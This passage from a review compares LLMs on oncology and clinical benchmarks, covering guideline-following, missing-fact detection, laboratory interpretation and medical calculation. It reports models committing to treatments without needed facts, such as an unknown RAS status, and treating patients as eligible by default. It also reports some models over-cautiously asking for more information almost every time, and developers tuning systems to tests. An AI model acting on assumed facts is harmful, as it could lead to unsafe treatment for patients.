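Rao and colleagues combined the stages and some miscellaneous questions into an index called PrIME-LLM. They plotted each model's accuracy in the five categories on a radar chart and divided the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. The index is meant to reward models that do well in every category. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a wider spread than for average accuracy, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from squaring, because area grows with the square of a shape's dimensions. A model with 90% accuracy in every category would score 0.81, and one with 81% would score 0.66. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

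More capable models did better on the index. Those built for reasoning averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others, and newer releases generally scored higher than older ones from the same company. The more capable models still did worst on the early stages.

A biopsy has usually settled the diagnosis before an oncologist chooses a first treatment, so a model's weakness in differential diagnosis matters more when a new problem arises during treatment. For example, breathlessness in a patient on immunotherapy could come from pneumonia, a blood clot, the cancer itself or lung inflammation caused by the drug. Steroids treat the inflammation but can make an infection worse. Models' weakness in choosing tests matters for the first treatment too, and it fits NOHARM's results, where the best models did better mainly because they left out fewer tests and follow-up steps.

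### Choosing among current models

Later tests suggest that scores can separate good models from bad ones but not the best from one another. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a safety test from the company Cortico, tested whether 20 models could recognise which patients needed urgent attention across 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 73.5, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, which was worse than sending every patient for urgent care. The test could not reliably separate Claude Opus 5.5 from four other models, whose scores ranged from 68.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 71.1 for Claude Fable 5.1. The other two were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

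A single score can also obscure the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Cortico reports that the six highest-scoring models missed 1.9% to 2.5% of serious cases and raised a false alarm in 27% to 29% of harmless ones. The older GPT-5.2 missed a similar share of serious cases, 2%, but raised a false alarm in 40% of harmless ones. A hospital that looked only at missed cases would see little difference, but its doctors would get more unnecessary warnings from GPT-5.2 and might start to ignore them.

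Companies now advertise their NOHARM results. AMBOSS reported 86.15% for LiSA on the current version's main score, which combines correctness and completeness. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Phull (2026) writes that his company's tool, Doximity Ask, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Medscape announced 88.6% for its model, compared with 86.2% for the best published competitor. With only 100 underlying patients, a lead of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. The leads will also mean less as developers tune their systems to the test, a practice that Wu and colleagues themselves describe.

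A model's safety also depends on how a hospital sets it up. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment in which 20 models responded to prepared clinical instructions. A brief safety reminder lowered the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. A published score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and the same model may be safer or more dangerous inside a hospital's software.

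A high score on a medical examination or a general test is therefore weak evidence about what a model will leave out of its advice. A high NOHARM score is better evidence, but only for the kind of outpatient question that NOHARM contains. A cancer centre could not use either score to estimate how often the model recommends chemotherapy without asking for a missing RAS result.

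## Can models follow cancer treatment guidelines?

Researchers began comparing chatbots' answers with cancer guidelines soon after ChatGPT's release, and the early results were poor. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how to treat breast, prostate and lung cancer. They wrote 26 descriptions of a diagnosis, most giving the cancer type and how far it had spread, and asked about each in four wordings, making 104 prompts. Oncologists compared the answers with NCCN's 2021 guidelines, because the model's training data ended that year.

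All 102 answers that recommended treatment included at least one that matched the guideline, but 35 of them (34%) also included one that did not. In 13 of the 104 answers, GPT-3.5 proposed something that was not part of any recommended treatment, most often a local treatment for advanced disease, a targeted drug or an immunotherapy. Chen, Kann and colleagues point out that even experts find it hard to spot a wrong recommendation among correct ones.

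The wording of the question also affected the answers. When it included the phrase "according to NCCN", 5 of 26 answers mixed correct and incorrect treatments, compared with 11 of 26 for two of the other wordings. All three raters agreed on only 62% of the scores, and they often disagreed because an answer did not make clear which treatments to combine.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The prompts also gave no biomarkers or earlier treatments, so the model hardly had to follow a pathway. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o in Addressing Complex Clinical Questions*, Meyer, Bresler and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a harder test. They wrote 135 questions from 45 pages of NCCN's rectal cancer guideline, allowed up to three clarifying questions for each, and had two physicians rate the answers on a five-point scale.

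GPT-4o answered 102 questions (75.6%) completely correctly without further prompting. Only eight answers (5.9%) contained wrong information, concentrated in decisions where the treatment depended on several conditions in sequence. This is a good result, especially since Meyer and colleagues put doctors' adherence to the guidelines as low as 60% to 70%, though doctors often have sound reasons to depart from them. The two raters agreed perfectly, which is surprising for free-text answers and may mean most questions had clear-cut answers.

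Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MedGUIDE*, tested whether models can follow the branches of a guideline. They took 55 NCCN decision trees for 17 cancers, used LLMs to write patient cases for each path, and asked 25 models to choose the right endpoint from all those on the tree. GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 64.4%. One question described a 16-year-old boy with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose lung metastases had disappeared after treatment. The guideline's next step was to consider radiotherapy to the lungs, but GPT-4.1 chose further chemotherapy and palliative surgery, even though its explanation mentioned the clear scan.

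The questions in MedGUIDE vary in quality. A medical student and five junior researchers in biology and related fields, none of them oncologists, rated a sample to train the filter that selected the rest. Every question also supplies the facts needed to answer it, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can detect that one is missing.

### A benchmark of decision points

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included missing facts in a much larger test, the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, which has 1,586 items from 69 NCCN guidelines and 419 from published case reports of colorectal cancer. In a guideline item, the model reads about a patient at one branch of a pathway and must say what should happen next. In a case item, it reads the patient's history and must name a drug regimen.

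The guideline items fall into six types. The table also includes the case reports, and its last column gives the share of items that none of the nine models answered correctly.

| Question type | What the model should do | Items | Best score | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel options | Choose between treatments that the guideline allows | 920 | 49.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 21.7% |
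| Missing information | Ask for the fact that the decision depends on | 348 | 24.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 47.4% |
| Handoff | Move the patient to another part of the same guideline | 136 | 14.0% (GPT-5.5) | 77.2% |
| Upstream routing | Choose the right pathway before choosing a treatment within it | 110 | 19.1% (GPT-5.5) | 64.5% |
| Unresolved evidence | Name the evidence that would show which pathway applies | 69 | 44.8% (MiniMax M2.7) | 34.8% |
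| Single path | Take the only path that the guideline supports | 3 | Not reported | 66.7% |
| Case reports | Propose the regimen that the patient received | 419 | 33.8% (GLM-5.1) | 66.3% |

A handoff occurs, for example, when breast cancer spreads to the brain and the doctor has to turn from the guideline pages on drug treatment to those on brain metastases. An upstream routing item might describe a patient with liver cancer and cirrhosis who needs staging before the doctor can decide whether to consider surgery, a transplant or drugs.

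Zhang and colleagues ran the test in May 2026 on models released between June 2025 and April 2026. On the guideline items, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 15.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models scored between 30.2% and 32.5%, too close to separate statistically. For 845 of the 2,005 items (42.1%), none of the nine models gave a fully correct answer, so even a perfect method of picking the best of the nine answers would fail on those items.

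The ranking depends partly on the mix of questions, because parallel options make up 58% of the guideline items. If the five main question types counted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would tie at about 24%.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each made an unsafe or premature commitment in about 21% of guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. An unsafe commitment means going ahead when the answer in the key is to stop, and a premature one means selecting a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made 331 such errors, up from 104 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stopped to ask for more evidence 4 times, down from 155.

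Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models more decisive so that they can work as agents. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not compare versions of one model trained in different ways.

### Marking an answer for the woman with colon cancer

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the missing-information type with a patient who has no RAS or BRAF result, much like the woman in our example. The model must reply in a fixed format that includes a decision (such as stop, proceed or send the patient to another pathway), the next step, any facts still needed, and the reasoning.

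A program then marks the reply by fixed rules, without using an LLM, so the same reply always gets the same mark. After repairing small formatting errors, it checks whether the model was right to stop or go ahead. If the model should have stopped, the program compares the facts it asked for with those in the answer key. It calculates precision, the share of the requested facts that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key's facts that the model requested, and combines them:

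F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model should have gone ahead, the program compares the words of the model's next step with those in the answer key and accepts a match when the overlap is at least 0.35. Each reply is graded correct, partial or incorrect, with labels for particular kinds of failure.

Suppose the key for our patient lists two needed facts, her RAS status and her BRAF status. The table shows how the program would probably treat five answers. For simplicity, we count all facts equally, although the real program gives less weight to common words.

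| Answer | Likely marking |
|---|---|
| Stop and ask for RAS and BRAF results | Correct, with an F1 score of 1 |
| Stop and ask for RAS only | F1 score of 0.67, with a label for missing a decisive fact |
| Stop and ask for RAS, BRAF, kidney function, heart disease and her own wishes | F1 score of 0.57 |
| Start panitumumab with FOLFOX | Incorrect, with a label for unsafe commitment |
| Start FOLFOX now, order both tests and revise the plan when they arrive | Probably the same label, if the model enters its decision as "proceed" |

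The first and fourth answers are marked as an oncologist would want. But the third scores lower than the second, even though it includes requests for both decisive results and the second omits one. The third answer's extra facts are relevant to her treatment but are not in the key, so they reduce its precision.

A tumour board might choose the last answer as an interim plan if she could not wait for the results. The program would treat this plan much like a recommendation for panitumumab, which could harm her. The 21% of items with unsafe or premature commitments may therefore include some defensible plans, but the study does not show how many.

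### How reliable the low scores are

Zhang and colleagues count 1,337 of the 1,586 guideline items (84%) as requiring the model to ask for more information before acting. That total includes all 920 parallel-option items, which they elsewhere describe as choices between permitted treatments, such as FOLFOX and CAPOX (capecitabine and oxaliplatin) after surgery for stage III colon cancer. These items may omit the facts needed to choose, such as the patient's other illnesses. If so, a model that chose FOLFOX without asking for those facts could be marked as unsafe for recommending a treatment that NCCN allows.

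The paper is inconsistent about how to judge a model that lists the correct regimen among several acceptable ones and then asks for more information. One part treats this as the right response, while another treats it as a common form of "knowledge-to-action gap", in which a model mentions the right next step in its reasoning but does not choose it. This gap occurred in 3% to 9% of items.

The seven more cautious models chose to proceed or redirect the patient in only 5% to 9% of items. They held back in the rest, and must usually have been right to do so. They lost most of their marks because the facts they asked for did not match the key. All nine models got a "partial" verdict on 481 of the 845 items that none of them solved. The average content score across the unsolved items was only 0.09 out of 1, so by the program's measure these were not near misses. A low score could mean that a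 model asked for irrelevant facts, or for sensible ones that were not in the key.

The same caution helps explain the very low scores on handoffs and routing. About 16% of guideline items called for the model to act or redirect the patient, but the cautious models did so only roughly a third to half as often. A model that asks for more information in almost every case cannot do well on these items, even if it knows the pathways. Caution is not the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.5 was much more willing to commit and still scored only 14.0% and 19.1%.

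Word matching may also lower the scores on handoffs and routing, because the same destination can be named in many ways. For example, "refer for resection" shares few words with "evaluate for surgical removal of metastases". On nine guideline items, all nine models were graded "incorrect", with no "partial" verdicts. All nine items involved moving a patient to another pathway, but Zhang and colleagues describe six of them as having an "ambiguous routing target". If the destination was unclear in those items, the failures were partly due to the questions.

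An LLM that was not among those tested, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, also helped write the guideline items. It did five of the eight steps that turned an NCCN document into questions and answers, and it might have misread a flowchart or left out a condition. *CancerGUIDE* avoids this risk by having clinicians trace the pathways from real patient notes, according to its 2025 paper, but that takes far more expert time.

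Two oncologists checked the answer key for 80 of the unsolved items without seeing any model's reply. Both could find 76 of the 80 answers (95%) in the guideline, and both judged only two to be wrong. This is good evidence that errors in the key do not explain most of the failures on guideline items. It is weaker evidence about whether another answer would have been equally good, and reviewers could call an answer "arguable", which did not count as wrong. Only three of the 80 items came from case reports, although case-report items made up a third of all unsolved items.

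Two other oncologists checked the marking program on 225 items. They agreed with it in 228 of 245 judgments (93.1%), and weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats near disagreements as less serious, was 0.94 for one and 0.79 for the other. These figures are probably too high, because the oncologists saw the reference answer and the program's mark before giving their own, and the paper credits two of its authors with this part of the work.

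Even a small error rate in the grading matters for the headline figure of 42.1%, because an item no longer counts as unsolved if one of its nine answers is correct. One of the oncologists accepted 91% of the "partial" verdicts and would have raised the rest to "correct". If those corrections fell at random, an item with nine partial answers would have a 57% chance of gaining at least one correct answer (1 − 0.91⁹). The real effect is probably much smaller, because most answers to the unsolved items had almost nothing in common with the answer key. But Zhang and colleagues are wrong to treat the oncologists' full agreement with the "incorrect" verdicts as support for the 42.1%, because all but nine of the unsolved guideline items had at least one "partial" answer.

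### Case reports as an answer key

In the case items, the correct answer is whatever the patient's own doctors prescribed. Doctors are more likely to publish a case if it is unusual, so the answer key overrepresents rare situations and experimental treatments. A model that recommended the standard regimen would often be marked wrong.

The matching is also strict. An answer needs an F1 score of at least 0.67 for drug names to count as a full match, and the program counts a combination such as FOLFOX as one name. Suppose the woman's tumour turned out to have a RAS mutation and her doctors gave her FOLFOX with bevacizumab. A model that proposed FOLFIRI with bevacizumab would match one of the two names and score 0.5, which counts as a partial match, even though NCCN lists both combinations.

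Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fail a case item even if it has learned the guideline, and they report results for case items and guideline items separately. The 42.1% figure combines the two. The figure for guideline items alone, 35.7%, is the better one to quote when discussing whether models can follow guidelines.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the guideline items, but in 6.0% of cases it recommended at least one drug that the reference answer ruled out, a higher rate than any other model. These errors of commission are worrying because the unusual choice of cases does not excuse them as easily as it excuses a mismatch between two acceptable regimens.

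### Whether the models had the guideline

Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the prompts contained the relevant guideline text. They compare the guideline items to a specialty examination and suggest retrieval as a possible remedy, so the models probably answered from memory. An oncologist would have the guideline open. If the models did not have the text, their scores partly measure how well they recall 69 long documents, some of which change several times a year.

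Models can answer more accurately when the prompt includes the relevant guideline text. When Li and colleagues put the correct decision tree into the prompt, the best score on their questions rose from 64% to 78%. More than a fifth of the answers were still wrong, so poor recall of the guidelines explains only some of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the failures probably call for a different system design rather than more training data. They did not train any models, so this is a hypothesis. Li and colleagues gave several older models extra training on the 55 trees. Most improved only slightly, but Meditron-7B, a small medical model with a very low starting score, nearly doubled its accuracy. These results lend the hypothesis some support, but the training was light and used only the trees. Neither study tested training on thousands of worked cases in which the correct step is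 to change pathway.

### How 75.6% and 37.2% can both be true

GPT-4o scored 75.6% on rectal cancer, while the nine models in the larger benchmark, all of them newer, scored 15.8% to 37.2%. This gap is much more likely to reflect differences between the tests than a decline in the models. Meyer and colleagues wrote questions about one cancer, allowed clarification, and had physicians read the answers, so a correct answer could earn full marks in any wording. In the larger benchmark, a model had one chance to reply, usually to a question with a fact missing, and a program compared the reply with a fixed list.

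A study of endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb) shows how much the score for the same answers can depend on the definition of success. *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making*, a 2026 article in ASCO AI in Oncology, describes a test of three models in March 2026 on 35 vignettes that two specialists wrote about patients who had already had surgery. Each model had to give the patient's stage, risk group and further treatment. An answer was fully concordant with the 2025 European guideline only if all three parts were right.

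| Model | Fully concordant | Major safety issue | Noticed a missing decisive fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.7% | 22.9% | 5 of 6 cases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6% | 54.3% | 3 of 6 cases |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.9% | 48.6% | 3 of 6 cases |

GPT-5.3 Instant was fully concordant in only one of the 35 cases. But its median score was 1 on a scale of 0 to 2, where 1 means the right treatment with a mistake in the staging, so it must have recommended the right treatment in at least 18 cases. Its answers were 3% correct if staging mistakes count as errors, but at least 51% correct if only the treatment counts. The safety results depend less on this choice. In about half the cases, the answers from two of the models could plausibly have led to significant overtreatment, undertreatment or other inappropriate care.

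None of these models was its developer's most capable at the time, and the guideline was recent, so the models may have relied partly on older rules. When the researchers supplied the full guideline for 12 cases in which no model had been fully concordant, major safety issues fell from 8 to 0 for Gemini and from 10 to 4 for Claude, but stayed at 5 for GPT-5.3 Instant. Some of the improvement could be luck, since there were few cases and they were chosen because the models had done badly on them.

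Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best of the nine models on NCCN's guidelines but had the most safety issues on endometrial cancer. This suggests that doing well on one set of guidelines does not reliably predict doing well on another.

In both the rectal cancer test and the large benchmark, models do best when they have to recall or choose among the treatments at a given point in a guideline, and worse when they must work out from several conditions which point applies. This is a serious weakness in oncology, where the right drug for one branch of a guideline can be wrong for the next. But neither 75.6% nor 37.2% estimates how often a model would give a patient bad advice, or how often its recommendations match a tumour board's for real patients.

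### Filling in facts that nobody supplied

A model given the guideline can still assume a fact about the patient. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this with the rules that determine when South Korea's national health insurance pays for a cancer drug. The rules cover cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, and a regimen can have up to 11 conditions.

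The study used three invented cases for each of 74 regimens. In one, the patient met every condition for insurance coverage. In another, she clearly failed at least one, and in the third, a necessary fact was missing. For example, insurance covers the drug topotecan as a second treatment for recurrent cervical cancer. If the case says that the cancer has returned but not how many treatments the patient has had, the right answer is "undeterminable". The prompt included a definition of this answer and instructions for when to use it.

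Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received the official guideline as a PDF. They correctly classified 93% to 99% of the eligible cases and 86% to 97% of the ineligible ones, but only 45% to 70% of those with a missing fact. In 196 of their 235 errors (83%), the models gave a definite answer without the necessary fact. In 188 of those 196, they classified the patient as eligible. The models thus mostly treated a condition as met unless the case included evidence against it.

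The errors were worst for uterine cancer, which had the most complicated individual rules. The models recognised only 17% of the uterine cases with a missing fact. They also tended to overlook footnotes and the subheadings that specify the purpose of treatment. Most missed a footnote that allows only designated hospitals to prescribe certain immunotherapies, a rule that appeared nowhere else. Many conditions in NCCN's guidelines are also in footnotes. Seo and colleagues tried a prompt that explained the document's structure and told the models to check each condition in turn, but performance did not improve significantly.

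Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most careful model in this test, declaring 28% of the patients with a missing fact eligible, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for GPT-5.4. On the NCCN items, however, Gemini committed too soon more often than any other model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the seven cautious models. A model's readiness to commit therefore depends on the task, and perhaps on details such as the form of the reply and whether the guideline is supplied, so a hospital could not look it up as a fixed trait of each model.

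The Korean study concerns payment rather than treatment, and it did not give the same cases to human reviewers, so the models' error rate cannot be compared directly with theirs. Its rule for missing facts is also stricter than a clinician's would be. Seo and colleagues note that a doctor may reasonably assume that a patient with no recorded treatment has had none, whereas an insurer requires proof. But not every missing fact can be inferred this way. Nothing else in the record of the woman with colon cancer could establish whether her tumour has a RAS mutation, and a model that treated the mutation as absent could recommend panitumumab, which might harm her.

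## Can models interpret the laboratory results on which cancer treatment depends?

The woman with colon cancer needs her RAS test only once, but she would have blood tests before each dose of FOLFOX, every two weeks, so that her oncologist could check whether her body had recovered from the last one. In 2024, some leading open LLMs could not reliably tell whether a result was above or below the normal range, even when given the range. Current models seem to make few errors that basic, and they calculate well when given the formula and a calculator. They are less reliable at picking the right result from a long record and at judging what it means for the patient.

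### What oncologists use blood tests for

Chemotherapy damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, usually fall after each dose and then recover. Many treatment protocols require at least 1.5 billion neutrophils per litre of blood before the next dose, though some accept fewer. If a patient's count were 1.1 billion, the oncologist would probably wait a week and might then reduce the dose. If the patient also had a fever and the count was still falling, they might need hospital treatment the same day.

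Kidney and liver test results affect the dose because those organs clear drugs from the body. The liver clears irinotecan, for example, so a patient with a high level of bilirubin, a waste product that the liver removes, may need a lower dose. According to *Individualized dosing in the precision medicine era*, a 2026 review, even minor differences in exposure to a chemotherapy drug can cause severe side effects or make the treatment fail.

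Tumour markers are most useful when tracked over time. A CEA level of 12 is encouraging if it was 40 two months ago and worrying if it was 4. Even a rise can mislead, because CEA sometimes goes up briefly when chemotherapy is starting to work. Oncologists therefore normally look at a scan before they change the drugs.

All of these decisions involve reading a result, which includes finding the right test, date and unit. Many also involve a calculation, and all end in a judgement about the individual patient. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, but most benchmark scores combine them.

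### The 2024 study of abdominal emergencies

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs on the records of 2,400 real patients. None of the cases was about cancer. The patients had come to the emergency department of a Boston hospital with abdominal pain, and each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel).

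The study tested Llama 2 Chat and four other models built on Llama 2, two of them with extra medical training. The agreement covering the hospital data prohibited researchers from sending the data to outside servers, so they could test only models they could download and run themselves. The study therefore did not test the best models of 2024, including GPT-4, which had scored 90.2% on MedQA compared with 58.4% for Llama 2.

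Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the complete records and were right 88.8% of the time on average. Given the same information, the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis, the easiest diagnosis, but did much worse on cholecystitis and diverticulitis.

Hager and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which the model started with only the patient's account of the illness and had to request any physical examination, laboratory tests or scans. The two medical models could not follow the instructions for this task. The other three lost a further 11 to 13 points across the 2,400 patients, partly because they made a diagnosis before they had the necessary results. OASST, the best of the three, requested pancreatic enzymes, a standard blood test for pancreatitis, in only 56.5% of patients with the disease.

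The most surprising failure was on a task that needs no medical knowledge. The researchers gave the models single test results with their reference ranges (the values considered normal) and asked whether each result was low, normal or high.

| Model | Low results recognised | High results recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

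Random guessing would get a third of these right, so two of the six figures are worse than chance. A conventional program can do the same task perfectly with two comparisons.

The models also recommended too little treatment for the sickest patients. When Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed appendicitis in patients who had their appendix removed, it recommended that operation 97.5% of the time. But the models rarely recommended surgery for a perforated colon or drainage of infected dead tissue in the pancreas. They also tended to omit the follow-up colonoscopy that checks patients with diverticulitis for colon cancer.

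Presenting the same examination findings, laboratory results and scans in a different order changed accuracy by up to 18 points. No single order worked best for every disease, so a doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis before deciding how to present the case. More information also often made the diagnosis worse. For example, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when its input was limited to the patient's history and laboratory results.

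Technical limits explain some of this. The models could handle only about 2,400 words at a time, including their own answers, and had to summarise longer records. The researchers also compressed the models to fit on a single graphics processor. Neither limit is likely to explain the reference-range failures, where the text was very short. Removing all normal laboratory results generally improved the diagnoses, which suggests that the models had trouble picking out the results that mattered.

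### Newer models on the same patients

Accuracy on these cases has since risen a great deal. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the version with complete information.

| Model | Tested by | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Hager and colleagues | 58.8% |
| OASST | Hager and colleagues | 67.8% |
| Clinical Camel | Hager and colleagues | 73% |
| Kimi 2.6 | Shen and colleagues | 74.6% |
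| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Shen and colleagues | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Shen and colleagues | 81.6% |
| GPT-5 | Shen and colleagues | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Shen and colleagues | 90.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B beat all the Llama 2 models at about an eighth of their size, so a hospital could now get better results from a model small enough to run on its own computers. DeepSeek-V4's score is close to the doctors' 88.8%, but the comparison is only a rough one because the doctors saw just 80 patients, a quarter of whom had appendicitis, compared with 40% in the full dataset.

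High accuracy on four common diseases doesn't extend to every emergency. GPT-5 scored only 33.7% on ER-Reason, another clinical test Shen and colleagues used.

Models have also improved at requesting tests. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, built an agent that starts from the patient's complaint and takes up to 20 steps to gather information. With the best of the models they tried, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, it correctly diagnosed 90.4% of the same 80 patients. Its score differed from the doctors' by about one patient, but the agent had to find the information itself, while the doctors received all of it at the start.

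The agent had an advantage over the doctors because it had already worked through the dataset's other patients and saved notes on which tests had helped and which mistakes to avoid. All those patients came from the same hospital and had one of the same four diseases. The doctors' cases included a few patients with other conditions so that the doctors wouldn't notice the pattern.

In a larger test on 400 patients, the agent was 11.2% more accurate on average than the same models using the 2024 procedure, and 9.1% more accurate than a version of itself without the notes. At a hospital in China, the notes improved accuracy by only about 5%, so part of what the agent had learned was specific to the Boston patients.

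Its choice of tests was also closer to what the hospital's doctors had ordered, with an average agreement of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for the older procedure. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a benefit from training a model on these cases specifically to choose the next test.

The large gap in diagnosis has thus mostly closed, and an agent with the right support can gather its own information. But these scores do not show whether newer models still undertreat severe cases, or still change their diagnosis when someone reorders the record. The dataset also contains only the first result of each laboratory test, so it cannot be used to test whether a model understands a trend. This is a serious limitation for cancer care, because treatment often depends on whether a count is recovering or a marker is rising.

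### Blood counts with and without the doctor's opinion

Older models also did badly on questions from specialists about laboratory results. *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which GPT-4 answered 14 of 30 such questions correctly and gave wrong or irrelevant answers to nine.

A more recent study, *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to cancer care. It used blood counts from 100 patients on their first visit to a Chinese hospital. A quarter had acute leukaemia or a related bone marrow disorder, and many of the others had slower-growing blood cancers. In August 2025, the models received each patient's history, every value with its reference range, the warnings from the cell-counting analyser, and the doctor's initial suspicion. They had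 to list the abnormal results, explain them, suggest a diagnosis and recommend what to do next.

Four laboratory physicians marked the answers for 300 reports (100 for each model) and found only one invented fact in the lists of abnormal results. The 2024 test was different, but this result suggests that models have become much better at comparing a value with its range. However, GPT-5 invented facts 12 times when it interpreted the analyser's warnings.

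There were more problems with judgement. All three models sometimes inferred a disease from an isolated result without enough support from the rest of the case. Grok 4 gave nine recommendations that were too generic for the patient's blood count.

The next table shows how often each model's leading diagnosis was correct, with and without the doctor's suspicion in the prompt.

| Model | With the doctor's suspicion | Without it |
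|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 72% |

The lower figures better show what the models could work out from the blood count and the history. They are still good results, but the cases were relatively clear because Ye, Qi and colleagues excluded patients whose counts were normal or only subtly abnormal, about half of those screened. The prompt also forbade disclaimers, to make the models give the most likely answer, so a model could not get credit for answering that the blood count alone was not enough.

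The drop of 14 to 17 points also matters when a model is used for a second opinion. If the prompt includes what the doctor suspects, the model's answer may match it partly for that reason, and the match is then weaker evidence that the doctor is right.

Newer models did well on textbook cases. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 100 teaching cases from a published book. The main diagnosis fully matched the reference answer in 88%, 84% and 82% of cases respectively. The models gave advice that was clearly unsafe or clearly departed from guidelines in 2%, 4% and 5% of cases. With 100 cases, an observed rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, so these differences between the models could be chance. The models may have seen the book in training, and each case includes the results a student needs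 to answer the questions.

### Tests of medical calculation

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can find values in a patient's notes and calculate with them. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes the current version of MedCalc-Bench as 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 medical calculators. Some calculators add up points, for example to estimate a patient's risk of bleeding. Others use an equation, and for these the model's answer normally has to be within 5% of the correct value.

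Early scores were low. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports that the best models given only the question reached 34.8% on one public leaderboard. Krohn-Grimberghe suspected that the models failed mainly because they had to recall formulas from memory, which doctors don't do. When he added the formula to the prompt, the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. More detailed instructions raised it only to 82.0%.

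Krohn-Grimberghe then gave GPT-5.2, with web search and other tools, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong, and it solved 140. If it could also solve the 902 questions that the weaker model had answered correctly, its total would be 94.7%. He attributed 19 of the 58 remaining errors to faults in the benchmark and could not decide about another 10. That leaves 29 probable errors by the model, or 2.6% of all the questions. This estimate is a little generous, because he did not run GPT-5.2 on those 902 questions, and he used the model's own assessment of its mistakes in deciding which were real.

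He estimates that recalling formulas accounted for about 30 points of the original difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the right values for only 3 to 5. Yet finding the right values matters most in a clinic, because software can supply a formula and do the arithmetic but will still calculate a result from a wrong number. Notes covering several hospital stays were a particular problem because models sometimes took a value from the wrong stay.

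The answer key also had serious faults. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the values from the notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the original test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein, and recorded a level that no patient could have.

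Four leading models, tested in February 2026 with web search and the ability to run code, scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the old answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues found that these scores understated the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. The true figures are uncertain because another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced most of the corrected answers. Doctors recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with 37 of the corrected answers, compared with 10 of the old ones.

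Some questions had no valid numerical answer. One asked for a correction that doctors apply to a sodium result when blood sugar is very high, but the patient's blood sugar was low. In 66 of the 887 questions with a reliable new answer, the correct response was that the score could not be calculated. The original key gave a number for these, so a model lost marks for declining to answer and could gain them for a meaningless number.

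### Working out a dose of carboplatin

A misread kidney test can lead to the wrong dose of carboplatin, a drug for ovarian, lung and other cancers. The kidneys remove most of the drug, so the dose depends on how well they work. Oncologists choose a target AUC (area under the curve), which measures the patient's total exposure to the drug over time. *Integrating International Consensus Guidelines for Anticancer Drug Dosing in Kidney Dysfunction (ADDIKD)*, a 2025 paper, reports that a higher AUC is associated with a more severe shortage of platelets, the cells that stop bleeding.

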